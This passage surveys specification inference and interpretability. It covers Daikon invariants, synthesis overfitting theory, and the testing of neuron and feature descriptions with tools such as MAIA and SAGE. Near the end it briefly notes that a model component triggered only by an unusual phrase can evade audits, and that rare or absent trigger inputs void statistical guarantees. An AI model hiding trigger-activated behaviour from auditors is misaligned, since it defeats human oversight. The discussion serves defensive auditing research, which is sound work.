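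A specification can correctly describe a program and still be too weak. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses a function that sorts every third element of a list and leaves the others in place. A full specification must also require the output to contain the same elements as the input. Without that requirement, a program that overwrites every third element with zero satisfies the specification as well as the correct program does, and proving that either program meets it will not reveal the omission.

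To detect such omissions, Yang and colleagues test specifications on individual cases. A good specification should accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones, which they obtain by running mutants of the correct program. The best model they tested, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote specifications that passed for 46 of 164 problems (28.05%). However, accepting an output requires a proof, and the same model could complete the proofs for only 50 of the 164 specifications that human experts had written. Much of the shortfall may therefore be due to poor proving. Poor proving can also make a bad specification pass, because a wrong output counts as rejected if the model fails to prove that the specification accepts it.

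*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) also uses test cases to check the specification a model has written, before a verifier checks the program against it. Daikon infers a specification from program runs and a proof then confirms it, whereas in these systems a model suggests the specification and tests provide evidence that it is the right one to prove.

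### Questions without a verifier

All of these methods depend on a verifier that can settle the question. *Agentic Interpretation* (Mitchell and Wang, 2026) considers questions that no verifier can settle, such as whether an external library is safe to use. The evidence may be in documentation, security notices and informal conventions, which a language model can read but a theorem prover cannot.

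One proposal is to break the question into small claims, each attached to a point in the program. For each claim, a language model searches separately for supporting and refuting evidence and grades each kind as absent, weak or strong. A claim can have strong support and strong refutation at once, so an analyst can see when the evidence conflicts. When a grade rises, the system re-examines the claims that depend on it. Grades never fall, so each claim can change at most four times, and the process must end if the set of claims is fixed.

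In the worked example, a program reads a payment request with one external library and checks its signature with another. A broad search first finds weak support for the claim that the reading library is safe. The system then analyzes the components together and finds that nothing checks certain fields of the request. This prompts a narrower search of the reading library's security notices, which finds strong evidence against the claim. The claim ends with weak support and strong refutation, so the overall security goal is strongly refuted.

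The libraries and notices in the example are invented, and Mitchell and Wang have not yet built or tested the system. Its rules keep the analysis orderly and leave a record that people can inspect, but they don't ensure that the model's grades are correct. Because grades never fall, a mistaken grade of "strong" stays in place. Still, most descriptions of neurons and features are closer to Mitchell and Wang's claims than to Daikon's invariants, and the evidence for them must come from something other than a theorem prover.

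## Experiments that vary the inputs

When no theorem prover can check an inferred rule, researchers can still test it on more inputs. How much they learn depends on how many inputs they try and how they choose them.

### How invariants settle as the test suite grows

In *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution* (2001), Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues ran Daikon on a short program that sums an array of numbers. Their test suite was 100 random arrays, each with 7 to 13 elements between −100 and 100. Daikon correctly inferred that the result equals the sum of the elements, but it also reported that the array always has 7 to 13 elements and that no element is below −100. When they instead drew lengths and elements from exponential distributions with the same averages, the invariants specific to the first suite disappeared.

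They also measured how the invariants change as a test suite grows, using *replace*, a program that finds text matching a pattern and substitutes other text. They ran Daikon on randomly selected suites of up to 3,000 tests and compared the reports in pairs. Differences shrank fastest between 500 and 1,000 tests. Between the suites of 2,000 and 2,500 tests, only 2.5% of the invariants that relate two variables had no exact match. Many of the differences were trivial, such as whether an array index had stayed between 0 and 92 or between 0 and 99. Substantive differences averaged far less than one per procedure.

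Ernst and colleagues suggest that the reports might be approaching the true set of invariants. But the suite of 3,000 tests differed from all the others more than it should have, and the researchers could not find out why.

A report can also stop changing because the new tests are too much like the old ones. When the same team fed *replace* completely random inputs, few contained a valid pattern, so the functions that read patterns rarely ran, and thousands more such inputs would have added little about them. Random inputs did help with an aircraft collision-avoidance program. Some pointed past the end of an array, and the invariants showed that the program was using garbage values to decide how to respond. Mostly valid inputs, generated from a grammar, gave invariants much closer to those from hand-written tests but missed some important combinations.

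### Test coverage

Programmers usually measure the thoroughness of a test suite by its coverage, the percentage of the program's instructions, branches or methods that the tests run at least once. Chircop, Colombo and Micallef (2017), in *Exploring the Link Between Test Suite Quality and Automatic Specification Inference*, examined whether Daikon infers better specifications from test suites with higher coverage. They built a 1,549-line system for bank transactions, wrote its specification by hand, and ran Daikon with nine combinations of tests. Besides unit tests, they wrote integration tests, which exercise several parts of the system together. Some tests of each kind made valid requests and others made invalid ones. The table gives five of the nine runs.

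| Tests | Number of tests | Instructions covered | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit, invalid requests | 9 | 14.4% | 20.50% | 26.67% |
| Unit, valid requests | 37 | 22.2% | 48.85% | 31.32% |
| Integration, valid requests | 50 | 70.0% | 93.13% | 29.63% |
| Integration, all requests | 94 | 90.1% | 95.75% | 27.68% |
| All tests | 140 | 91.2% | 97.93% | 27.73% |

Recall rose with coverage, and a linear model based on instruction, branch and method coverage explained about 90% of its variation. Integration tests did better than unit tests here, as system tests had in the ESC/Java experiment. Precision hardly changed, because running more of the code led Daikon to find more patterns that held only by chance, along with more true rules. With all 140 tests, Daikon reported 898 invariants that matched the handwritten specification and 2,340 incorrect ones.

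Most of the accidents came from the values in the tests. The tests used fixed amounts of money, so Daikon reported that an amount is always 200, 100 or 50. A test that deposits 100 covers every instruction in the deposit routine, and repeating it covers them again without varying the amount. Daikon can express the rule that a deposit raises the balance by the amount deposited, but none of the nine runs produced it. Chircop and colleagues recommend running each piece of behaviour many times with different values.

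The 97.93% figure also overstates Daikon's recall. Daikon found some correct invariants that the researchers had not thought of, and when they added these to the specification, the best recall fell to 77.69%. But they judged precision strictly, counting "the amount is at least 35" as incorrect because the system should accept any amount from zero up.

A probing dataset can also have good but unhelpful coverage if it activates every feature of a model at least once, each only in similar passages.

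### Keeping the tests that change the specification

One remedy is to judge a test by whether it changes the inferred specification. *Improving Test Suites via Operational Abstraction* (Harder, Mellen and Ernst, 2003) describes a loop that does this. The loop starts with an empty suite and takes one candidate test at a time from any source. It infers a specification from the suite with and without the candidate, and keeps the candidate only if the two specifications differ. It stops after n rejections in a row.

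Their example is a function that returns the absolute value of x, with n = 3 and a small set of templates:

| Candidate x | Inferred condition on x | Inferred statements about the result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | x = 5 | result = x | keep |
| 1 | x ≥ 1 | result = x | keep |
| 4 | unchanged | unchanged | reject |
| −1 | x ≥ −1 | if x ≥ 1, result = x; if x = −1, result = −x; result ≥ 1 | keep |
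| −6 | none | if x ≥ 1, result = x; if x ≤ −1, result = −x; result ≥ 1 | keep |
| −3 | unchanged | unchanged | reject |
| 0 | none | if x ≥ 0, result = x; if x ≤ 0, result = −x; result ≥ 0 | keep |
| 7 | unchanged | unchanged | reject |
| −8 | unchanged | unchanged | reject |
| 3 | unchanged | unchanged | reject and stop |

The loop ends after five tests with a correct description of the absolute value, but this depended on a lucky order. If 7 and −8 had come before 0, then −3, 7 and −8 would have been three rejections in a row, and the loop would have stopped with the false statement that the result is always at least 1.

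Harder and colleagues set n to 50 and used eight C programs with 163 known faults. The loop's suites averaged 19 tests and detected an average of 50.2% of each program's faults. Suites that covered every branch averaged 29 tests and detected 48.6%. After adjusting for suite size, the researchers found that the loop was significantly better at detecting 65 of the faults and branch coverage at 33. The loop did better on faults that change a computed value without changing which statements run. Adding its tests to branch-covering suites worked better than either method alone. A stricter form of coverage, which follows each variable from where the program sets it to where it is used, detected more faults (67% against the loop's 46% on seven programs) but needed more than twice as many tests.

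They also added tests at random and compared each inferred specification with the one from the full pool of tests. On average, the specification improved quickly for about the first 15 tests and slowly after that, while fault detection kept rising quickly until about 53 tests. So a specification can look nearly settled while the tests still miss many faults that more tests would find.

### Looking for inputs that break the rules

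The loop above needs someone to supply candidate tests. In *Eclat*, Pacheco and Ernst describe a tool that generates its own tests and uses the inferred rules to choose which ones a programmer should look at. Eclat infers rules from runs that the user believes are correct, then runs new inputs and records which rules they break. If an input breaks only rules about what a routine returns or the state it leaves behind, Eclat reports a possible fault. If the input also breaks rules about how the program calls the routine, Eclat treats it as illegal and discards it. Eclat counts only violations of high-confidence rules.

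For a small stack class with eight passing tests, Eclat generated 475 inputs and reported four. Two of them exposed real errors. Removing an item from an empty stack made the item count negative, and comparing a stack with null caused a crash that several earlier studies of the same class had missed. The other two reports were false alarms caused by gaps in the tests. For instance, the original tests had only checked for numbers that were in the stack.

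DSD-Crasher, a tool by Christoph Csallner and Yannis Smaragdakis, adds a prover to this process. Daikon first infers rules from test runs. The prover, ESC/Java, uses those rules to exclude unintended inputs while it searches for possible crashes. DSD-Crasher then runs the program to check whether each suspected crash happens.

When a new input breaks a rule that these tools inferred, the rule may have held only by chance on earlier inputs, the program may have a fault, or the input may be one the program was not meant to accept. The last two explanations don't apply to neurons, because nobody specified what a neuron should do and a language model accepts any text, so if a neuron's activity contradicts its description, the description is wrong.

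### One neuron on several datasets

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neuron 221 in the final layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the ones that activated this neuron most strongly were about the meaning of songs. Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones began with a date and described historical events. Among 198,085 sentences from novels, the top ones described characters taking documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of pockets and briefcases. An analyst who used only one of these datasets would have had a clear and confident but incomplete description of the neuron.

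To find out how common this was, two annotators read lists of ten sentences from four datasets, without knowing which lists showed top activations and which were random. Both annotators saw a shared pattern in 20 of 25 top-activation lists for neurons, compared with 4 of 29 random lists. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

The annotators also saw patterns in 27 of 33 lists for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons. A clear theme among the top examples is therefore poor evidence that a unit represents a concept. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute these patterns largely to how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences near each other, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours with something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the neighbours differ from one dataset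 to another. Annotators also sometimes see patterns that aren't there, which explains some of the remaining cases.

They recommend testing on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its own results may avoid the illusion because it uses the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets, and each neuron's top examples came from at least two of them. It also studies only neurons that promote one particular next token, which should behave more consistently than other neurons.

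An analyst who pools datasets and reads only the top activations can miss patterns that separate lists for each dataset would show. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared pairs of datasets, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all ten of the strongest sentences in one dataset activated the neuron more than any sentence in the other, so a combined top ten would come entirely from one dataset and leave out the other's pattern.

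### Matching and non-matching inputs

Bolukbasi and colleagues examined patterns that people found. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They took a random 300 neurons from those with the best descriptions, which were the roughly 1,700 that, by their count, scored at least 0.8. OpenAI had reported fewer in its announcement. They read each description as a strict claim that the neuron is active on text that fits the description and on no other text.

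That claim can fail in two ways, so they built two sets of sentences for each neuron:

- To detect descriptions that were too broad, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each one in a sentence. They then checked whether the neuron was active on it.
- To detect descriptions that were too narrow, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fit the description.

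Precision was 0.64, meaning that 64% of the fitting phrases activated the neuron. Recall was 0.50, so half of the phrases that activated the neuron did not fit its description. One "days of the week" neuron was active on *Wednesday* but not on *Thursday*. A neuron for "four-digit years" was active on 1959 but not on 2003. The original scores were no help in identifying the better descriptions, since their correlation with the new F1 scores was −0.1. (All 300 had high original scores, so there was not much variation to correlate.)

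Huang and colleagues show how a bad description can get a perfect score. The original test used ten excerpts, five with top activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The score falls only if the excerpts include "2001". If a fraction p of the corpus contains it, the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

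1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If "2001" appears in one excerpt in a thousand, the description gets a perfect score about 99.5% of the time, even though it is wrong about half the things it names. Random text almost never contains the cases that would contradict a specific description. The 95% accuracy that Tigges and colleagues reported has the same weakness.

### The strongest activations and the whole range

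Another likely cause of the low recall is that GPT-4 wrote each description from the five excerpts that activated the neuron most strongly, while Huang and colleagues counted a neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero. A description based on those excerpts can easily leave out text that activates the neuron only weakly.

Daikon would make similar mistakes if it were given only the calls with the largest results. Suppose someone tests the absolute-value function on every whole number from −10 to 100 and keeps only the ten calls with the largest results. All ten inputs are positive, so Daikon would report that the result always equals the input.

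Paulo and colleagues found that using examples from the whole range of activation strengths can make descriptions too broad. Weak activations may also matter little, since Tigges and colleagues could switch most of them off with little effect on the model's predictions. An auditor who wants to know what a component mostly does can reasonably concentrate on strong activations. But an auditor who wants to claim that a component is never active on some topic has to consider the weak ones too.

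*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the ten excerpts that activate a feature most strongly, but tests its descriptions of the feature on other excerpts with high, medium and low activations.

### Agents that write their own test inputs

A dataset contains only the inputs somebody happened to collect, but an AI agent can write a new input that distinguishes between two descriptions. The reverse engineers Yona described do this by hand.

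In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) built MAIA to do this for models that process images. MAIA used GPT-4V, a model that accepts images as well as text, to write small programs that ran experiments on a neuron. It usually began with the 15 images that activated the neuron most. It then formed a hypothesis and tested it by generating or editing images, for example by replacing a bow tie with a plain shirt. It measured the neuron's activation on the new images, revised the hypothesis and continued until it was ready to write a description.

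MAIA's descriptions of 100 neurons from each of three models predicted activations better than those of MILAN, an older system that only labels a fixed set of the images that activate a neuron most. They were often about as good as descriptions by human experts with the same tools. MAIA did worse when Shaham and colleagues let it use only top images from the dataset or only generated images. It needed the dataset images to form a hypothesis and new images to test it.

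A second experiment shows why new images help. A classifier had learned four dog breeds from images in which each breed usually appeared against one kind of background, so a neuron could seem to detect a breed when it really detected the background. The images that activate a neuron most can't show which it detects, just as calls with the larger number first can't show whether a function returns its first argument or its larger one. MAIA experimented on 50 of the classifier's neurons and picked 22 that seemed to respond to the breed alone. On images with the backgrounds swapped, a classifier retrained on those 22 neurons was 83.7% accurate, compared with 78.6% for one using neurons chosen from MILAN's labels, 77.9% for one using all 50 neurons, and 73.1% for the original classifier.

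MAIA also drew conclusions from too few images and tended to interpret results as support for its current hypothesis. To reduce this bias, Shaham and colleagues let it ask a new instance of GPT-4V, which had no access to the earlier experiments, to describe the images. MAIA's tools sometimes failed too. For example, a request for a flagpole without a flag could produce one with a flag, which would spoil the test.

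### SAGE and its successors

SAGE applies the same idea to features of language models. It begins with several hypotheses about a feature and writes a test sentence for each. If the sentence activates the feature as predicted, SAGE can accept the hypothesis. If the match is partial, it revises the hypothesis. If the result contradicts the prediction, it tries another sentence to find out why. It rejects the hypothesis after repeated failures. If it accepts several hypotheses that don't overlap, the final description includes all of them.

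The public database Neuronpedia described one feature in the model Qwen3-4B as "English negative contractions using 'n't'". SAGE tried *won't* and *don't*. Neither activated the feature, so SAGE narrowed the description to *can't*.

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia on ten features from each of four layers in three models. In one test, a language model wrote new sentences from a description, and a sentence counted as a success if it activated the feature at least half as strongly as the strongest original example. SAGE had a higher success rate in all 12 layers. The largest gain was from 0.12 to 0.67, and one of the smaller gains was from 0.12 to 0.23. The other test measured the correlation between predicted and real activations on excerpts from the whole activation range. The gains on this test were usually much smaller, with Neuronpedia scoring between 0.52 and 0.70 and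 SAGE between 0.65 and 0.83.

The sentence-writing test favors narrow descriptions. If a feature is active on *can't* and on the names of rivers, for example, the description "can't" will still produce successful sentences every time. An agent that writes inputs from its own description will soon notice if the description is too broad, but it has no reason to write about rivers. Huang and colleagues could detect such omissions because they started from text that activated the neuron.

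In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) partly address this with matched controls. For each hypothesis, their agent writes 12 inputs that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. One feature was first described as responding to expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting, but the experiments showed that it mainly responded to informal French. For another feature, descriptions about code and about scientific writing did equally well, so the agent reported that the feature had no single meaning.

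Their overall results are less convincing than these examples. They ranked the original description of each feature against up to four revised ones, and a revised one came first for 63.5% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But with four revised descriptions, a random ranking would put one of them first 80% of the time, so the win rates alone do not show that revision helps.

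*From Input to Output* (2026) describes a newer agent, DAFI, with a tool that can insert every token in the model's vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token, and record which ones activate a feature. The agent can therefore find omissions without guessing where to look. This would find the rivers, at least those whose names are single tokens. For features that depend on more context, the agent still has to guess which surrounding text to use.

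All these experiments take far more computation than writing a single description. SAGE uses roughly 26,500 tokens per turn. *AnyBottle* (2026) calls MAIA impractical for a dictionary of thousands of features but practical once another method has narrowed them to a handful. The agents also sometimes return no description. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), MAIA's first run produced none for about 30 neurons across two image models.

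### When the search stops

SAGE stops when it has accepted or rejected every hypothesis or reached a maximum number of turns. A final review can trigger more tests, but at most three times. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent stops after a fixed number of rounds, such as five, or earlier if the leading description stays the same and no new counterexamples appear. DAFI continues until the description meets all its criteria or refinement stops. These rules, like Harder and colleagues' rule of stopping after n rejections in a row, limit how long the search runs. They depend on what the search has found so far, so they can't rule out kinds of counterexample it never tried.

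Even the last statement in the absolute-value table, that the result is at least zero, can be false. Java's standard function returns a negative number for exactly one 32-bit integer, −2,147,483,648, because its positive version is too large for 32 bits. Someone testing random 32-bit integers would need about 4.3 billion tries on average to find this exception, and would never find it by testing only ordinary numbers such as 7 and −8. A programmer who knows how computers store integers would try it immediately.

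Language models have far more possible inputs and no comparable list of suspicious values. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion three-token passages. An agent can test only a tiny share of them, and it tends to choose those suggested by its current description. If a component becomes active only after an unusual trigger phrase, its description may pass every test because nobody thought to try that phrase. Shaham and colleagues similarly warn that MAIA's failure to find a problem is not evidence that there is none. Testing a description on a random sample from a known source of text can at least put a bound on how often it is wrong on text from that source. Inputs that an agent invents provide no such bound, though they are more likely to reveal a specific mistake.

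## Theory of why inferred descriptions overfit

Daikon overfitted when it reported that a bank deposit is always 200, 100 or 50, because the rule matched every observed example but failed on others. Adding more varied inputs removes such rules one at a time. Theory can estimate how many inputs are enough, and the estimate depends on how many different rules the tool could have proposed.

### Daikon's chance test

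Daikon's filter against coincidences is a simple version of this estimate. For each property that held in every run, Daikon calculates the probability that random data would have satisfied it. It prints the property only if that probability is below a limit the user can change.

Take the property "x is never 0". Suppose the observed values of x span a range of r whole numbers that includes 0, and that every number in the range is equally likely. One value misses 0 with probability 1 − 1/r, so s independent values all miss it with probability

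(1 − 1/r)^s

In the array-summing program that Ernst and colleagues used in their first tests, the first element of the array ranged from −99 to 96, so r = 196. For 100 arrays, the formula gives (195/196)^100 ≈ 0.60, so it is unremarkable that none of them began with a zero. Daikon did not report at the program's entry or exit that the first element is never zero, but it did report this at the head of the loop. The program passes that point about eleven times per array, so Daikon had 1,107 observations there, and (195/196)^1107 ≈ 0.003, well under the limit of 0.01. But these were repeated observations of the same 100 arrays. Ernst and colleagues later changed Daikon to count a value only if the program had set the variable since the last observation. Duplicate text in a probing dataset can mislead in the same way, because ten copies of one press release provide little more evidence than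 one.

The test also depends on how it models random data. For the property a < b, the Daikon manual of June 2025 gives the confidence as 1 − 1/2^n after n observations, as if each were a coin toss. Three observations give 0.875 and seven give 0.992, which is enough to pass the default limit of 0.99. Suppose a tester always calls the earlier function, which returns the larger of two numbers, with the larger number first. Daikon would not print "first argument > second argument" after three calls, but it would after seven, although the rule is false. The formula misleads here because the tester's ordering is not random. Ernst and colleagues warn that the limit is not the probability that an invariant is true of all inputs, and that it only helps to decide which invariants are worth printing.

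They also recommend a much stricter limit than 0.01 for real use, because Daikon may check millions of candidate rules. If a million candidates each have a 1% chance of passing by luck, about 10,000 will pass. A tool that considers more rules therefore needs more evidence for each.

### Spurious candidates

Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019), in *Overfitting in Synthesis*, worked out this relationship for tools that write small programs or invariants to meet a given specification. The tools use *counterexample-guided synthesis*, which runs in rounds and starts with no examples. In each round, a learner proposes an expression that agrees with all the examples so far. An oracle, usually a theorem prover, either proves that the expression meets the specification or returns a counterexample, which the learner adds to its examples before trying again.

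The learner may use only expressions from a *grammar*, a set of rules for building them, which serves the same purpose as Daikon's templates. A richer grammar can express more solutions, but also more spurious candidates, which fit the examples and still violate the specification. Padhi and colleagues define the potential for overfitting, Ω, as the number of these:

Ω = the number of expressions in the grammar that agree with every example but do not solve the problem

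Suppose the problem is again to find the larger of a and b, and the examples are (5, 2), (9, 4) and (7, 1). A grammar that contains only "a", "b", "the smaller" and "the larger" has one spurious candidate, "a", so Ω = 1. Adding two conditional expressions, "a if a > 4, otherwise b" and "a if b < 5, otherwise b", raises Ω to 3, because both fit the three examples but are wrong. A further example, (3, 8), eliminates "a" and reduces Ω to 0 in the original grammar. In the expanded grammar, Ω falls only to 2, because both conditionals correctly return 8.

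Adding expressions to a grammar cannot lower Ω, since every spurious candidate in the smaller grammar is also in the larger one. But Ω does not determine which candidate the learner picks. A learner that tries short expressions first may never reach the spurious ones.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Padhi and colleagues measure a grammar's expressiveness by k, the number of different functions it can express. The expressions x + x and 2x count as one function because they always give the same result. If k = 1, the learner needs no examples because it has only one function to choose from, but it can solve very few problems.

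Let |X| be the number of possible inputs, |Y| the number of possible outputs, and m the number of counterexamples the learner may see. The number of different sequences of at most m counterexamples is

t = Σ |X|! |Y|^i / (|X| − i)!, summed from i = 0 to m

because there are |X|!/(|X| − i)! ways to choose i different inputs in order and |Y|^i ways to assign outputs to them. A learner that involves no randomness makes one proposal after each sequence, so it can make at most t different proposals. If k is greater than t, the grammar contains some function f that this learner never proposes. Now let the specification be "behave exactly like f". A solution exists, but the learner can't reach it within m counterexamples, however helpfully the oracle chooses them. A different learner that happens to guess f first would solve the problem immediately.

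With eight possible inputs, yes-or-no outputs and two counterexamples, t = 1 + 16 + 224 = 241. There are 2^8 = 256 functions from those inputs to those outputs, so if the grammar can express them all, every learner will miss at least 256 − 241 = 15 of them.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests, because it guarantees only that each learner has some hard problem, not that ordinary problems are hard. Padhi and colleagues also prove a version for infinitely many inputs, but it applies only to grammars that express uncountably many functions. Languages whose expressions are finite strings of symbols, including English, can't do that. The evidence that richer grammars cause trouble in practice therefore has to come from experiments.

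### Five tools and six grammars

Padhi and colleagues ran five synthesis tools on 180 problems that each required a loop invariant. They gave each tool six grammars, each containing the previous one, and allowed 30 minutes per attempt. With richer grammars, every tool failed on some problems it had solved with a simpler one. For example, when the grammar gained multiplication by a constant, CVC4 failed on 21 such problems.

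A richer grammar also takes longer to search, even when the learner doesn't overfit. To separate the two effects, Padhi and colleagues counted rounds in LoopInvGen, one of the five tools. They compared pairs of successful runs on the same problem with different grammars, and the richer grammar was slower in 65% of pairs. The number of rounds did not change in 67% of those slower cases, which suggests that the longer search caused the slowdown. It rose in 27% of them, which means that the oracle had to reject more spurious candidates, so overfitting explained only a minority of the slowdowns.

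The problem fib_19 shows the effect. A loop starts with x = 0 and y = m, where m is between 0 and n. It adds 1 to x until x reaches n, and also adds 1 to y whenever the new x is greater than m. The task is to find an invariant that proves y = n when the loop ends.

| Grammar | What it adds | Time | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalities | equality, "and", "or", "not" | no solution | |
| Intervals | <, ≤, >, ≥ | 0.32 s | 19 |
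| Octagons | addition and subtraction | 2.49 s | 57 |
| Polyhedra | multiplication by a constant | 2.48 s | 57 |
| Polynomials | multiplication of variables | 55.3 s | 76 |
| Peano | arbitrary integer arithmetic | 68.0 s | 88 |

With both the Polyhedra and Peano grammars, LoopInvGen ended with the same invariant: y ≤ n, x ≤ y, and either y = m or x is at least as large as both m and y. This invariant uses only comparisons, so the Intervals grammar was sufficient. The extra operators only gave the learner more incorrect conditions to try. By round 28 with the Peano grammar, it was proposing conditions such as (m − n)(x − y) = 1, which happened to fit the examples so far. The Equalities grammar, however, could not express a solution.

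Nobody knows in advance which grammar a problem needs, so Padhi and colleagues ran several copies of each tool at once, each with a different grammar, and took the first solution any copy found. A solution in a small grammar is also a solution in the large one, so the only drawback is the extra computing time. This reduced failures for all five tools, and failures now tended to decrease as the richest available grammar grew.

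They also built a version that uses less computation and alternates between grammars in a single process. It orders the search by the estimated number of expressions, which is about c^s for expressions of size s in a grammar with c building blocks. Expressions of size two in a grammar with 20 building blocks (about 400) therefore come before expressions of size four in a grammar with five (625). On the problems from a 2018 competition, the winning tool solved 115 in a total of 2,191 seconds, and LoopInvGen with the new search order solved 117 in 429 seconds.

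In all these experiments, overfitting wastes time but never produces a wrong answer, because the oracle rejects every spurious candidate. A language model that describes a neuron from a handful of excerpts has no oracle, so a spurious candidate can become the published description. Agents that search for counterexamples can reject some spurious candidates, but they can't prove that a description is right. A theory that allows for some error and estimates its size is more useful for descriptions.

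### Describing a neuron as learning in reverse

*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) gives a theory of why inferred descriptions of neurons in vision models overfit. Ordinary machine learning searches for a network that matches a human concept, such as "cat", on a set of training examples, while neuron description searches for a human concept that matches a given neuron on a probing dataset. Since the two searches have the same form, existing results about learning from finite samples also apply to descriptions.

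The simplest case is accuracy. This is the share of inputs on which the concept is present and the neuron is active, or the concept is absent and the neuron is inactive. The derivation takes three steps.

1. Take a single concept and n inputs drawn independently from some source. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance that the measured accuracy differs from the true accuracy by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²).
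2. The method does not test one concept. It tests a whole set C and keeps the best, which may have won by luck. The chance that at least one measurement is off by ε or more is at most the sum of the separate chances, |C| · 2e^(−2nε²).
3. Set this sum equal to δ, the risk that the analyst will accept, and solve for ε:

ε = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n )

With 1,000 candidate concepts, 10,000 inputs and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), ln(40,000) ≈ 10.6 and ε = √(10.6/20,000) ≈ 0.023, so all 1,000 measured accuracies are within about 0.023 of the true values. The concept with the highest measured accuracy is then at most about 0.05 less accurate than the best concept in the set, because its score may be up to 0.023 too high and the best concept's score up to 0.023 too low.

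Step 2 is the same precaution as a stricter limit in Daikon. Its effect on ε grows slowly with the number of candidates, because only the logarithm of that number enters the formula. Other measures of agreement need more inputs. Yan and colleagues define recall as the share of inputs that activate the neuron among those that show the concept. (Huang and colleagues called this precision, since they took the neuron's activity as the truth and the description as the prediction.) Only inputs that show the concept help to estimate recall, so their number replaces n in the formula. If the concept is present in 10 of the 10,000 inputs, ε = √(10.6/20) ≈ 0.73, and a measured recall of 0.9 would be compatible with a true value of 0.2.

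| What the inputs measure | 1 candidate | 1,000 candidates | 1,000,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 10,000 inputs | 0.014 | 0.023 | 0.030 |
| Recall, 1,000 inputs with the concept | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Recall, 10 inputs with the concept | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.94 |

Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, but ten inputs are too few to estimate recall well even under a sharper calculation. Suppose the neuron is active on all ten inputs that show the concept. If the true recall were only 0.35, this would happen with probability 0.35^10, or about 0.00003. That is negligible for one concept, but across 1,000 such concepts, the chance that at least one would get ten out of ten is nearly 3%. Estimating recall within 0.05 under the same conditions takes about 2,100 inputs that show the concept. If the concept occurs in one of every thousand inputs, the probing dataset needs about 2.1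 million inputs.

Accuracy has a tighter bound, but that is not a good reason to rely on it instead. Yan and colleagues simulated a neuron that was active on 5% of inputs and a concept present in 0.1%. Accuracy settled fastest of the five measures they compared, while recall was much slower. But the true accuracy was 95%, even though only 1.8% of the inputs that activated the neuron showed the concept. A description that matched no input would also have been 95% accurate.

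### English and unfamiliar inputs

The bound assumes that the concepts come from a finite set and that the inputs are independent draws from one source. Both assumptions are reasonable for the vision methods that Yan and colleagues study, which choose labels from a list. One of these lists has 1,198 concepts.

A model that writes free English has no such list. It can add a qualification for every excerpt it has seen, much as the conditional expressions in the example above fitted every call. English allows a description such as "words to do with boats, except in poetry, and sometimes *bank*". An English phrase also isn't a definite function, because somebody has to judge what matches it.

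Testing on fresh data solves much of this problem. If a describing model writes one description and an evaluator then scores it on new inputs, the evaluator is testing only one candidate, however many the model could have written. The first column of the table applies, and 10,000 fresh inputs are enough to measure accuracy to within 0.014. This test reveals overfitting but doesn't prevent it. The test becomes less reliable if somebody scores many drafts on the same fresh inputs and keeps the best one, because each draft then counts as a candidate. Fresh data also can't make up for a shortage of inputs that show the concept. With only ten such inputs, the error bound is 0.43 even for a single description.

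The second assumption is harder to repair, since an auditor's inputs are often unlike those in the probing dataset. Suppose no input is more than w times as common in the audit as in the source of the probing dataset. Then the error rate in the audit is at most w times the error rate on that source. This guarantee can be very weak. Suppose the source is ordinary text, a description is wrong on 0.1% of it, and malicious prompts make up 0.1% of it but half of the audit. Then w is 500, and the description could be wrong on every malicious prompt. If a trigger phrase appears in the audit but never in the source, w is infinite and the bound gives no information.

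Yan and colleagues open with a medical example where this matters. A neuron in a model that reads chest X-rays seems to detect cloudy areas in the lungs but really responds to markings that one hospital puts on its images. If the markings and the cloudy areas always occur together in the probing dataset, both concepts get the same score. More images from the same source would make that score more precise but wouldn't help distinguish the two concepts.

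The bound also does not cover inputs that an agent writes to test its own hypotheses. Those inputs fit better with Padhi and colleagues' theory, in which a single well-chosen counterexample can eliminate a candidate, however rare that input is.

### Sets of candidate concepts

A single label doesn't show whether other labels fit almost as well, so Yan and colleagues propose returning a set of concepts. They make 100 new datasets, each the same size as the probing dataset, by drawing inputs from it at random with repeats allowed. They run the description method on each dataset, then add labels to the set, most frequent first, until it accounts for at least 95 of the 100 runs. The set is larger for neurons whose labels vary more across runs.

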